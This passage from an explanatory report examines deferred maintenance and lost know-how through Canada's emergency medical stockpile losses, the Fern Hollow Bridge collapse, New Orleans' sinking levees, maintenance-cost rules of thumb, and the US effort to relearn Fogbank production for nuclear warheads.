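Investment had grown 44-fold while the staff had only tripled. The agency was investing about $2.2 million a year per employee, up from about $150,000. The comparison is crude, since an expensive drug takes no more work to store than a cheap one, and contractors may do some of the work. But it suggests that the government found it much easier to pay for new goods than for people to look after them.

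### Write-offs of $331 million

Auditor General Hogan's office returned to the subject in *Public Health Emergency Stockpile*, which it published on October 29, 2026. The auditors put the agency's write-offs of expired and damaged goods at over $331 million, CityNews reported. This equals about a year and a half of investment at the current rate, or 66 years at the pre-pandemic rate.

Poor upkeep explains only part of this. The agency bought more than four billion items during the pandemic and distributed just over half of them before demand fell sharply. According to its own figures, reported by the Western Standard, the agency still held 64 million expired masks, gloves, gowns and other protective items that it had bought between 2020 and 2022 for $150.7 million. These were roughly 3% of the items it never distributed, and some may already be counted in the auditors' $331 million. In 2020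 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, and running out would have been much worse than having too much. The surplus was probably also too large for hospitals to use up before it expired.

Still, the agency has paid another $20.1 million to store those 64 million items, or 13% of their purchase price. An expired product is worth less than the zero that the depreciation formulas assign it, because the owner pays to store it until somebody takes it away. Agency officials told the House of Commons health committee that they cannot deploy expired medical devices and must recycle or dispose of them. An owner with an obvious surplus therefore saves money by giving goods away while someone can still use them.

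The agency's purchase of bird flu vaccine suggests that it had not learned to justify its quantities. In June 2024 it decided to buy 800,000 doses without analysing how many it might need, and it went ahead with 500,000, CJME reported. By March 2025 it had obtained 870,000 doses in total, to protect people such as farmers and veterinarians. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Bird flu response working, but risks to public and animal health remain* (2026) found that more than 95% of them expired unused in February 2026, which means fewer than 43,500 were given.

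An unused vaccine may still have been worth buying, just as fire insurance is worth having even if the house never burns down. Ordering before doing the analysis can also be sensible when an outbreak may be close. But the agency had 20 months between its decision and the expiry date. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026) reported in May 2026 that the agency had approval to spend money on more doses but had still not decided whether to renew the reserve. This looks like the same fault the auditors found in 2021.

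The vaccine was also expensive to keep in stock. Doses bought after June 2024 lasted 20 months at most, so maintaining a permanent reserve with the same shelf life would mean replacing at least 60% of it each year.

The government accepted the October audit's recommendations and pointed to recent progress, according to NetNewsLedger's *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (2026). The opposition Conservatives accused the government of failing to learn from COVID-19. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that anything will change, because managers also promised to act on the 2010 and 2013 audits.

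The Department of National Defence had similar problems, although the armed forces presumably have much more experience running warehouses. On the same day, Hogan's office reported that the department lacked reliable information about its ammunition and had significant gaps between what it needed and what it held, according to The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026).

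### The freezer losses

In December 2024 the agency lost drugs worth more than $20 million because a freezer door was slightly open. The public found out almost a year later, when the loss appeared in the annual federal accounts. The Canadian Press' *Health Canada won’t explain loss of $20M in pharmaceuticals from national stockpile* (2025) reported that officials blamed a "temperature deviation" and would not give details. In February 2026, members of Parliament learned that a box inside the freezer had shifted and expanded in the cold, pushing the door open, according to Ritchie (2026). One member said the drug cost more than $2,000 a vial, which would make the loss roughly 10,000 vials.

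These drugs had not expired, but an expiry date is valid only if the owner stores the product as the manufacturer instructs. The life of a frozen drug therefore also depends on the freezer, the thermometer, the alarm and the person who responds to it. An agency that budgets only for replacing expired drugs will leave out the cost of maintaining this equipment and staffing the response.

Stacey Mantha, one of the agency's directors general, told the committee that an outside company validated every freezer once a year, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Such a check can show that a freezer reaches and holds the right temperature, but it is unlikely to show that a badly placed box will push the door open three months later. More frequent checks of the same kind would not have found the problem, just as a hospital that never tests the switch between its generator and its wards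 would not find a fault in the switch by testing the generator more often. Mantha agreed that there had been a "system error" in the agency's quality management. More than a year after the loss, the agency was still writing a master plan for validating its equipment, which it expected to finish by the end of March 2026.

If a freezer were only inspected once a year, a fault would go unnoticed for six months on average, and the drugs would spoil long before then. But a freezer runs all the time, unlike a standby generator, so a thermometer connected to an alarm can alert staff in time to shut the door or move the drugs. The alarm itself sits idle until there is a fault, so its failure can stay hidden.

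The audit's findings on the freezers are therefore worrying. The agency took nine months to produce an action plan, and the auditors found that it had still not dealt with some of the main causes, including the temperature monitoring system and freezer capacity. Capacity may matter because boxes in an overfull freezer are more likely to press against the door, and staff need spare cold space if a unit fails.

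The second loss, which CityNews reported in November 2026, was smaller. A freezer broke down, and the agency had to destroy $2 million worth of a drug for responding to a biological threat. The loss appears in the accounts published that autumn, which would normally cover the fiscal year ending in March 2026. If they do, the agency recorded the loss in the same fiscal year that its official told the committee Canadians could feel secure.

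A swollen box caused one loss and a mechanical failure the other, but in both cases the drugs became too warm before anyone intervened. A reliable alarm and a spare freezer would probably have protected against both causes, and against others that nobody has foreseen. The losses averaged about $11 million a year over two fiscal years. Two incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, but if they are typical, preventing half of such losses would be worth up to $5.5 million a year, or 2.5% of what the agency now invests in the stockpile.

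The agency said that the second loss did not affect its ability to respond to the threat, because it had another treatment in stock. This redundancy is useful if the two drugs are kept in separate freezers. The smaller loss may only reflect what happened to be in the freezer that broke, so it is not evidence of better protection.

A flood in 2024 destroyed medical equipment in one of the stockpile's warehouses, at a cost of about $10 million, according to an internal memo reported in *Parks ‘Harmful’ Says Agency* (Blacklock’s Reporter).

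The agency reprimanded nobody for the first freezer loss. Officials said several factors had contributed, including operating procedures that needed changing. Mantha argued that punishing people who report problems would create a culture of silence, according to openparliament.ca. This seems right for a stockpile, where managers depend on warehouse staff to report faults that nobody else would see. But not punishing staff makes deadlines for managers more important. Nine months is a long time to plan repairs to equipment that protects drugs worth millions of dollars.

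Officials also refused to name the lost drugs, saying this could reveal how Canada prepares for chemical, biological and other attacks. The concern is reasonable, because an attacker might choose a threat for which the country had just lost its treatment. But at the February hearing, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois member, asked how Parliament could exercise real control over the stockpile if the agency justified major losses on national security grounds. Auditors can examine what the public cannot see, but Hogan's two reports on the stockpile came five years apart. The annual accounts are more frequent but list only goods the agency has already lost, so they would not show a problem such as a broken freezer alarm until the freezer's contents had spoiled.

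## Bridges and levees with postponed maintenance

Inspectors had been describing holes in the steel legs of Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge since at least 2005, but the city, which owned the bridge, had not repaired them. On the morning of January 28, 2022, the bridge fell about 100 feet into the park below with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Nobody died, but several people were badly hurt. The levees in New Orleans's post-Katrina flood defences can lose their protection even while in good repair, because the ground beneath them is sinking and the sea is rising.

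### The Fern Hollow Bridge

The bridge's designers chose uncoated weathering steel, which forms a dense layer of rust that protects the metal underneath. It costs slightly more than ordinary steel but saves the owner the expense of painting. The steel needed little upkeep as long as somebody cleaned the drains, because the protective layer forms only if the steel can dry out between wettings. *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), a report by the US government's transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how water from the deck's clogged drains ran down the legs and collected with debris at the bottom. The steel there stayed damp and kept rusting.

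By 2022, corrosion had eaten away much of a steel plate that tied the two sides of the southwest leg together near its foot. When the plate failed, the leg gave way, and the rest of the bridge fell within seconds because no other part could take over the load. A computer model showed that the bridge would have carried that morning's traffic if its steel had kept its original thickness, even with twice the planned weight of asphalt on the deck. The bus weighed about 22 tons, under the posted limit of 26.

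The table combines NTSB's account with the inspection reports and city documents described in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Decades of Neglect*.

| Year | What inspectors reported | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Legs need paint where water leaks onto them | Did not paint them |
| 2005 | Hole of 2 by 4 inches in the southwest leg; about 15 years of life left in the bridge | Did not repair the leg |
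| 2007 | Rusted-through stiffeners in the legs need reinforcing | Hired engineers to plan a rehabilitation |
| 2009 | Drains clear | Replaced downspouts, installed temporary cables, postponed a rust-inhibiting coating and never applied it |
| 2011 | Some drains clogged again; bridge in poor condition | Did not clean them |
| 2013 | Hole of 11 by 11 inches in the southwest leg | Posted a weight limit in 2014 |
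| 2018 | Severed cross-brace could fall onto the path below | Removed it in January 2019 |
| 2021 | Holes of up to 12 by 12 inches; drains clogged | Planned no repairs |

The city cleaned the drains only once in 17 years, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported, although experts recommend doing so at least once a year.

Whether the city made a repair depended largely on the priority inspectors gave it. Under Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) rules, priorities ran from 0, for work needed within seven days, to 5, for routine work. Between 2005 and 2021, inspectors gave four items a 0. Two concerned weight-limit signs, one a rusty light pole and one the loose cross-brace, and the city dealt with all four. Inspectors gave repairs to the rusted legs a 2, for work needed within 24 months. They recommended these repairs in every report but one from 2007 onwards, but the city never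 made them.

PennDOT's tracking system produced reports only on priorities 0 and 1. Lower-priority items "fall off of any type of report", PennDOT's assistant chief bridge engineer told investigators. The priority codes make sense for a single inspection, because a beam about to fall is more urgent than a rusty one. But a repair's priority did not rise when the city missed the deadline, so a repair due within two years still had the same priority 14 years later.

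The inspections were also poor. Inspectors did not clean off the rust before measuring or properly record how much steel remained. They rated the bridge's main structure as "poor" when their own descriptions justified "serious" or "critical". The engineers who calculated its safe load in 2014 assumed too little asphalt, used a wrong factor for the strength of the legs and left out the local damage to the southwest leg. A correct calculation would have led the city to close the bridge. The NTSB doubts that better steel measurements alone would have changed the city's response, since the city was already ignoring the recommended repairs.

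Federal reviewers did not catch these problems. They rated Pennsylvania's inspection programme compliant or substantially compliant on most of 23 measures in most years. But when they reviewed 19 bridges elsewhere in the state, they found that seven load calculations were inaccurate, rested on invalid assumptions or lacked important documentation, so Fern Hollow was probably not the only bridge whose weight limit was too high.

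The engineer who designed Fern Hollow also designed a similar bridge in West Virginia, built in 1972, a year before Fern Hollow opened. When investigators visited, its drains appeared to have been cleaned recently, and its owner had coated the vulnerable steel in 2020. They saw no corrosion on its legs, and an inspector described it as in fair condition. The comparison makes it hard to blame the design or the steel alone for Fern Hollow's collapse, though one bridge is weak evidence, and the weather and traffic may differ.

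### What the repairs would have cost

In 2007 a city official requested $300,000 to repair the bridge's cross-bracing. The city instead paid a contractor $147,733 for the temporary cables, the Post-Gazette found. Ten years later, inspectors recommended a restoration costing an estimated $1.5 million, which nobody funded, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse*. The estimate is plausible given a PennDOT plan, reported by TribLive, that priced work on 11 bridges at $10.8 million for a moderate programme and $41.4 million for a full one, or about $1 million and $3.8 million per bridge. The plan also listed Fern Hollow, but gave no cost for it and did not mention the corroded legs.

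After the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed, the federal government made up to $25.3 million available to replace it, according to PennDOT's *Fern Hollow Bridge Project*. WITF's *Fern Hollow Bridge reopens less than a year after its collapse* (2022) reported that officials still hoped to stay within that sum when the bridge reopened in December 2022.

Dividing the replacement cost by the repair cost overstates the saving, at $17 for each dollar of repair, because the city would have had to replace the ageing bridge eventually. The saving depends on how long the repair would have postponed that expense. With a 3% discount rate and costs counted from 2017, postponing a $25.3 million replacement from 2022 to 2032 would have saved $5.6 million, or $3.80 for each dollar of repair. Postponing it to 2042 would have saved $6.60 per dollar. The repair would have paid for itself if it had kept the bridge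 in service for about two and a half extra years. These figures leave out the injuries and the 11 months without a bridge, so the true saving would have been larger.

The repair was a bargain, but at $1.5 million it was expensive for Pittsburgh. From 2018 to 2021, the city spent $1.2 million of local money on inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges, or about $300,000 a year, so the repair would have taken five years of that budget. Federal funds, however, were available for replacing the bridge. After the collapse, the city's spending rose to $1.27 million in a single year, still less than the cost of the repair.

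### Levees on sinking ground

After Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers built 350 miles of levees and floodwalls around the New Orleans area, along with gates and pumps. The system cost $14.6 billion (Frank, 2025, *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades*). The Corps designed it to withstand a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Even at full strength, the system has a 26% chance of facing a surge larger than it was designed for within 30 years.

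How large a surge a levee can stop depends on its height above the sea, which three processes reduce. The levee's weight compresses the soft soil beneath it. The whole area is also sinking, partly because people extract water, oil and gas from underground. The sea is rising too, which is a form of obsolescence. An inspector who checks only for healthy grass and cracks could miss that a levee is a foot too low.

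When a levee loses a foot of height, the increase in flood risk depends on how quickly surges become rarer with height. If a surge one foot higher is half as likely, a levee with a 1% chance of being overtopped each year would have a 2% chance after losing a foot, and its chance of being overtopped at least once in 30 years would rise from 26% to 45%. Some sections are sinking by up to 28 millimetres a year, according to the Wikiwand article *Hurricane & Storm Damage Risk Reduction System*. At that rate, a levee loses a foot in 11 years, even without any rise in sea level.

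By 2013, two years after the Army Corps of Engineers' deadline for completing most of the New Orleans system, some levees had already sunk below the required height. *Sinking Sections of New Orleans Levee Prompt Repair* (Claims Journal, 2013) reports that the Corps was spending $1.3 million to raise about 4,000 feet of levee, which was cheap at about $325 a foot.

Forecasts of when the system as a whole will fall below its standard vary widely. WWNO's *Army Corps Assesses Need For Levee Improvements* (2019) reported that this could happen as early as 2023, while the Corps' later evaluation gave 2073. The dates probably refer to different things. The first may be when the weakest sections fall short, and the second is the end of the 50-year period for which the Corps has planned repairs.

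To raise a levee in New Orleans, workers scrape off the grass and a protective fabric layer, pile on more earth and restore the surface, according to Scientific American's *After a $14-Billion Upgrade, New Orleans' Levees Are Sinking*. The added weight compresses the soil further, and some sections may need raising more than once. In 2021 the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed raising 50 miles of levee, mainly along Lake Pontchartrain, and building or rebuilding some floodwalls, for $1.1 billion. It proposed similar work on 49 miles west of the Mississippi for $602 million, according to The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts* (2021). Together, the two projects would cost $1.7 billion over about 50 years, or $34 million a year. WRKF's *US Army Corps Says Feds Should Fund $3.2 Billion Levee Upgrade* reports that another Corps study put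 the cost of maintaining the system for 50 years at $3.2 billion, or $64 million a year.

Routine operation, repair and replacement cost extra. The Corps estimated these costs at $38 million over ten years when it was preparing to hand the system over to local authorities, according to The Lens' *Sinking levee shows difficulty of protecting New Orleans from flooding*. That is $3.8 million a year, which looks low for a system that includes the world's largest pumping station.

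Raising the levees and routine upkeep would together cost $38 million to $68 million a year, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the building cost. By the upkeep formula, paying this forever at a 3% discount rate would add 9% to 16% to the building cost. Levees are therefore much cheaper to maintain, relative to their initial cost, than a medical stockpile.

Newer plans suggest that raising levees may account for a higher percentage of the cost of purely earthen defences. The Hayride's *Army Corps awards $400M contract for Lake Pontchartrain storm surge protection* reported that $1.7 billion of the estimated $3.7 billion for a levee project on the nearby West Shore of Lake Pontchartrain is for future raising and environmental mitigation. The New Orleans system also includes expensive gates, pumps and concrete walls, so raising its levees is a smaller share of the total cost.

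### Who pays to raise the levees

Local flood authorities pay for routine upkeep with property taxes. But according to The Lens, the contract between the Corps and the state does not require local authorities to restore height lost to sinking ground or rising seas. Frank reported that the federal laws that paid for construction did not fund this work either. So for years nobody had a clear duty to pay for restoring the levees' height, even though losing height is the main way they lose their protection.

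Under the current plan, the federal government pays 65% of the cost of raising the levees, and state and local bodies pay 35%. The Corps began studying the problem in 2019, and Congress authorised the work west of the Mississippi in 2022. In May 2026, the Corps and its partners signed an agreement to design that work, and they expect to award the first construction contract in 2029, according to the state's coastal authority (CPRA, 2026). A levee that sinks by 28 millimetres a year would lose 280 millimetres (11 inches) between 2019 and 2029, so an agency needs to start planning long before a levee is too low.

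The Corps told Frank that it had always known the levees would need periodic raising, and that it remained committed to maintaining their protection. In its evaluation, the Corps calls failure to do so an "unrealistic scenario" because Congress requires protection against the 1% surge. That requirement does not provide the money, but flood insurance is another reason to expect action. If protection falls below the required standard, the area could lose access to federal flood insurance, which covers 74% of homes in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, compared with less than 4% nationally. Homeowners would notice that loss long before a hurricane tested the levees, whereas Pittsburgh's drivers had no comparable warning that a repair was about 12 years late.

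The insurance rule may also have kept the standard low. Congress wanted to restore insurance eligibility quickly, and the Bush administration declined to pay for protection against a surge expected once in 200 years.

### Whether early maintenance saves money

The Gipster (2025), a blog, claims that every dollar withheld from maintenance today costs $6 to $8 in later repairs, but gives no source. Similar numbers are common in road engineering. US highway agencies have long reproduced a chart in which a road surface loses about 40% of its quality over the first three quarters of its life and another 40% soon afterwards. In the chart, renovation that costs $1 before the steep drop costs several dollars after it. For concrete structures, the engineer W. R. de Sitter proposed a "law of fives" in 1984. Under this rule, $1 spent on good design and construction is equivalent to $5 of maintenance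 before corrosion begins, $25 once damage has started and $125 when it is widespread.

Both rules compare the prices of work at different stages of decay. They show that late repairs are more expensive, but not how much early treatment saves over an asset's life, because the owner has to keep paying for that treatment. Suppose that sealing a road costs $1 every five years and keeps it sound indefinitely, while an unsealed road needs $7 of rebuilding every 15 years. At a 3% discount rate, sealing forever has a present cost of $6.20 and repeated rebuilding $12.30. Rebuilding therefore costs about twice as much as sealing in the long run, even though each rebuild costs seven times as much as each sealing. The saving from sealing is smaller if some roads would have lasted longer than 15 years without it.

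Other studies measure bridges' condition but not costs. ENR's *Poor Disclosure Deepens States’ $1T Deferred-Maintenance Problem* cites one in which average bridge ratings fell from 4.64 to 2.67 over 30 years without regular upkeep. This is good evidence that neglected bridges decay, but it cannot show how much money an owner saves by maintaining them.

High ratios are most plausible when a cheap part protects an expensive one. On a bridge, clean drains keep salt water off the steel legs, and a sealed deck protects the structure beneath it. In a building, fixing a roof leak can save the ceilings, wiring and floors below. But many repairs cost about the same whenever the owner makes them. For example, leaving a fallen speed-limit sign on the ground for a year does not damage the bridge, although drivers may be less safe.

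A levee that is a foot too low needs roughly a foot of earth whether the Army Corps of Engineers adds it this year or next, and postponing $1.7 billion of work for a year saves $51 million at a 3% discount rate. But the delay is expensive because of the risk of flooding. If the delay raised the chance of a flood that year from 1% to 2%, waiting would save money only if the flood caused less than $5.1 billion of damage. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm in US history, caused far more than that. The case for raising the levees on time is therefore strong even if the earthwork never becomes more expensive.

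Running an asset until it fails is sometimes cheaper than replacing it early. A fan in a visitor centre, for example, might fail once in ten years on average and be as likely to fail when new as when old. If an emergency replacement costs $800 and a planned one $500, waiting for failures costs an average of $80 a year. Also replacing every fan that reaches five years raises the yearly cost to $157, because the new fans are no more reliable than the old ones. Replacing such parts early wastes money even if a failure is very expensive, though a backup or a test may then be worthwhile. For parts that do wear out, waiting for failure makes sense only when the breakdown is cheap, harmless and easy to notice, which is true of light bulbs in a corridor but not of the steel legs of a bridge.

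Maintenance can also come too late in an asset's life to be worthwhile. If Pittsburgh had planned to replace Fern Hollow in 2019, a $1.5 million restoration in 2017 would have been hard to justify. The city could have skipped the restoration as long as it closed the bridge once the legs became unsafe.

### Why backlog estimates differ

Applying one savings ratio to all of a country's overdue repairs would be especially unreliable, because nobody knows how large the backlog is. *Meeting the Trillion-Dollar Challenge* (Fonseca Sarmiento, Yashodhar and Zhao, 2025), a study for the Volcker Alliance, a public finance nonprofit, estimates US deferred maintenance at about $1 trillion, or 4% of yearly output, and forecasts that it will keep growing. Yet an earlier Volcker report had already put it at more than $1 trillion, then 5% of output, according to *Cost of deferred maintenance for U.S. infrastructure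 tops $1 trillion* in Transportation Today. The figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

The trillion-dollar figure also varies in scope. A tool kit for officials by Fonseca Sarmiento and colleagues attributes it to the federal and state levels together, while their case studies place it "across states". The difference is large because federal agencies alone reported a backlog of $370 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $171 billion in 2017, according to ENR.

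The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit that helped to fund the Volcker research, estimated in July 2025 that state and local governments had about $105 billion of deferred maintenance on roads and bridges, according to ENR. Much of the gap between this and $1 trillion is because Pew left out schools, universities, water systems and other buildings. But California reported $61.5 billion for its transport department alone in 2022, which would be 59% of Pew's national total, though the state has only about an eighth of the US population. Its officials are probably counting work that others leave out. Pew's total may also be too low because, according to The Gipster, it comes from states that track the problem and covers only the backlog accumulated since 2004.

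Some estimates are the total cost of specific overdue repairs. Others are the difference between what a government should have spent on upkeep over many years and what it did spend, which is how FacilitiesNet's *Report Offers Roadmap for States on Deferred Maintenance* defines deferred maintenance. The second method needs no inspections but depends on an assumption about how much upkeep was necessary. Other figures are forecasts. Pew found that more than 30 states expect funding shortfalls totalling $86.3 billion through 2035. This amount may overlap with the existing backlog, so the two should not be added without checking.

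Many governments publish no usable figure for deferred maintenance. Fonseca Sarmiento and colleagues found that 20 states did not mention it in their capital budgets, which set out planned spending on buildings and infrastructure. The other 30 did, up from the 23 that ENR reported for 2019, but most of them mainly discussed schools and universities. Few mentioned deferred maintenance for transport, possibly because states often pay for transport from separate budgets funded by fuel taxes.

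Even an accurately measured backlog can shrink without any repairs being made. Arizona's figure for one recent year was negative because it included the demolition of obsolete buildings, whose repairs were no longer due. By the same accounting, the collapse of Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge would have removed its overdue repairs from the city's backlog.

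## Lost manufacturing knowledge in the US nuclear weapons programme

In 2000 the United States began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Engineers needed more of a material in the warhead, code-named Fogbank, that a government plant had made in the 1980s. They struggled for years to make it because the country had stopped production and most of the people who knew how had left.

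Fogbank's composition and exact function are secret. In 2007, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains US warheads, told senators that Fogbank was an "interstage material". According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb and helps the first set off the second.

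### The plant, the records and the staff

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee closed its Fogbank plant after it finished the last W76 warheads in 1989. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that only a pilot facility for making small test quantities remained. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left.

NNSA knew this in 2000 and rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, and to relearn the process in the pilot facility in the meantime. It also planned to develop a substitute material.

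The new plant was due in March 2005 but opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site was out of practice at both building factories and making Fogbank. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction. The pilot facility ran from 2000 to 2003, after which its funding went to other warhead programmes until 2004. NNSA had dropped the substitute for Fogbank at the outset because it was confident that it could repeat its earlier production. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

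In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly to preserve its technicians' skills. Accounts that give $92 million count the substitute twice. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads.

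The overrun was only about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. But GAO counted the one-year delay from the end of a seven-year schedule. NNSA needed about eight years from the start of the programme to make usable Fogbank, although it spent part of that time building the plant and was short of money for some of it.

### The impurity that nobody had recorded

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs warheads, published its own account in 2009. According to The War Zone's summary, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and used it in a plant that met modern safety standards. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, and it did not work as intended.

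The old purification method had left an impurity that changed the material's structure, and a later step in production depended on that change. The original makers had not known this and had never controlled the impurity. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

More thorough records would have helped with many other problems, but they could not have explained the impurity, because nobody understood it, including the retired workers. Those workers could make good Fogbank only as long as they kept using the same methods and materials. An organisation that wants to preserve such a process should therefore keep samples of the product and its ingredients as well as instructions. It could also ask a new team to make the product from the written instructions while the old plant is still running.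 This would reveal some of the gaps in the instructions while the experienced workers could still help fill them.

NNSA disputed GAO's account. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which the agency denied losing the recipe or the knowledge. NNSA blamed the plant's closure and the retirements, and argued that any new production line for a complex material brings difficulties. NNSA may well have had the recipe, in the sense of a list of steps, but the list left out something essential, so the two accounts are closer than they look.

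### What an archive can replace

Records can still save time and money if people can find them. From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium pits (the cores in which the nuclear explosion starts) that are in today's US warheads. The plant documented its work thoroughly, but it shut down after a raid by federal investigators, and hundreds of boxes of its records went to a vault in Denver, where people nearly forgot about them.

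Los Alamos scanned some of the reports around 2000 and resumed the work in 2019 (Coggeshall, 2020, *Raiders of the lost archive*). By mid-2020 staff had quick electronic access to about a quarter of the technical reports. The archive once spared NNSA a $2.5 million test, because Rocky Flats had already done the experiments. Staff found 29 helpful documents within 20 minutes, but they knew to look only because former Rocky Flats employees remembered the work. When those employees retire, their successors will depend on the database that Los Alamos is building.

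Los Alamos now uses the Rocky Flats records to make better decisions about pit production, according to *The knowledge issue* (Kritter, 2026). The records are not enough to restart production. A former manager of pit manufacturing told Coggeshall that restarting it from the records would be like recreating the Sistine Chapel from drawings.

The laboratory also films experienced workers explaining their jobs. One of the interviewers told Gibson (2023, *You can't download a brain*) that a machinist with 40 years' practice may recognise a good part by its smell or by the look of the sparks. Many trainees can learn from the same video, which is useful when experts are scarce. But experts can describe only what they have noticed, so videos would not have revealed Fogbank's impurity.

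### Maintaining warheads without exploding them

Fogbank's history is part of a wider effort called stockpile stewardship. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, according to Webster (2012), a set of Los Alamos slides. While testing continued, it usually replaced weapons after 10 to 15 years, so nobody studied how they aged. Congress then told the Department of Energy to maintain the stockpile without nuclear testing, and in 1996 the department started a programme to keep existing weapons in service for another 20 to 30 years.

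The work begins with surveillance, in which technicians take sample warheads apart and look for ageing in components such as explosives and valves. Physicists study how materials behave under extreme pressure, for instance by imploding mock pits and photographing them with X-rays. They use these results, together with data from old nuclear tests, to check computer simulations of a whole weapon. If an ageing part threatens to make a weapon unreliable, engineers replace it in a life-extension programme, and the laboratories certify that the changed weapon will still work.

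The United States has replaced a complete readiness test with many partial ones. Partial tests can miss faults, which is a good reason not to change anything the old nuclear tests covered. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to a substitute because Fogbank had a record in those tests, and in 2000 computer models could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way. An ordinary manufacturer that lost a recipe could try another ingredient and see whether the product worked. NNSA cannot do this without explosive tests, so old manufacturing knowledge is more valuable to it.

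### Budget and staff

Congress gave NNSA $20.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2026, and a separate tax law added $3.9 billion, according to Department of Energy budget documents. NNSA requested $27.4 billion for 2027, which is 35% more than the regular 2026 budget, but only 13% more when the added money is counted. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that the request includes $6.5 billion for managing the stockpile and $8.8 billion for modernising production, an increase of 65%. Much of this spending goes beyond upkeep, since NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once.

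GAO found in 2010 that shrinking the warhead stockpile would probably do little to cut the cost of running facilities and supporting services, because a sizable part of that money goes to basic capabilities. A country may need nearly as many experts to maintain a hundred warheads as a thousand, whereas halving a stock of masks roughly halves the cost of replacing them.

The weapons complex gained 13,000 people when NNSA took over the contract for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Most of that increase presumably reflects the change of management, since another office of the department previously ran the contract. Los Alamos's figures are more informative about lost experience. Gibson reports that 646 employees retired and 3,353 joined in 2021 and 2022, and that nearly 30% of the staff were under 35. The laboratory hired about five people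 for every retirement, so it has enough recruits, but each experienced worker has more people to train.

### Restarting production

Making pits again is a much larger task than making Fogbank again. NNSA wants to be able to produce 80 pits a year, as close to 2030 as possible, at Los Alamos and Savannah River. The main building at Savannah River alone has a cost baseline of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is more than the regular weapons budget for all of 2026. Only part of this cost comes from lost knowledge, because Rocky Flats would also have needed expensive work to meet modern safety and environmental rules if it had stayed open.

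Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to solve a pit-ageing problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If they are right, the existing pits will last long enough to give the country more time to relearn how to make them. But ageing is only one reason for making new pits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*, two planned warheads, the W87-1 and the W93, now determine how many NNSA needs and how soon.

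In November 2026 NNSA restored another lost capability when it approved Y-12 to resume making "binary" alloy, a metal for the cases that enclose essential parts of a warhead. NNSA had relied on a limited supply of old material for 20 years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Such a reserve gives managers time to rebuild a production line, but it also lets them postpone the work until the material runs out.

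The refurbishment of the B61 bomb also relied on old material. GAO found that NNSA could not produce a substitute for one critical material, but took the original from decommissioned bombs. NNSA also needed less of it than planned, because officials had cut the number of bombs. A GAO official told Congress in 2020 that future warheads will need some explosives that NNSA has not made at scale since 1993.

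Fogbank production was therefore one of several capabilities that NNSA had to rebuild after it stopped using them. The programme as a whole kept working, and it delivered the last of the refurbished W76 warheads in 2018. However, its large overall budget did not prevent the interruption at the pilot facility, where the work was small in scale and had no immediate customer.

### What secrecy conceals

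Other losses may not be publicly known. GAO's public report on Fogbank is a summary of a classified one. NNSA says the new Fogbank is as good as the old or better, but outsiders cannot check this. In February 2009 the agency announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76, yet in June the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) reported that the Navy had apparently received none.

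Studies of pits are also hard to obtain. Spaulding reports that until summer 2026, NNSA withheld even an unclassified summary of a study of plutonium ageing by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. That August, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a nonprofit that opposes the pit programme, sued for the release of a study of pit production (Horwath 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*).

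Secrecy probably also made it easier to lose the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. If a company loses its process for making an ordinary plastic, its engineers can consult textbooks, patents and people who worked for its competitors. Only a small number of people with security clearances ever learned to make Fogbank, and no competitor had a copy of the process.

### Whether continuous production would have been worthwhile

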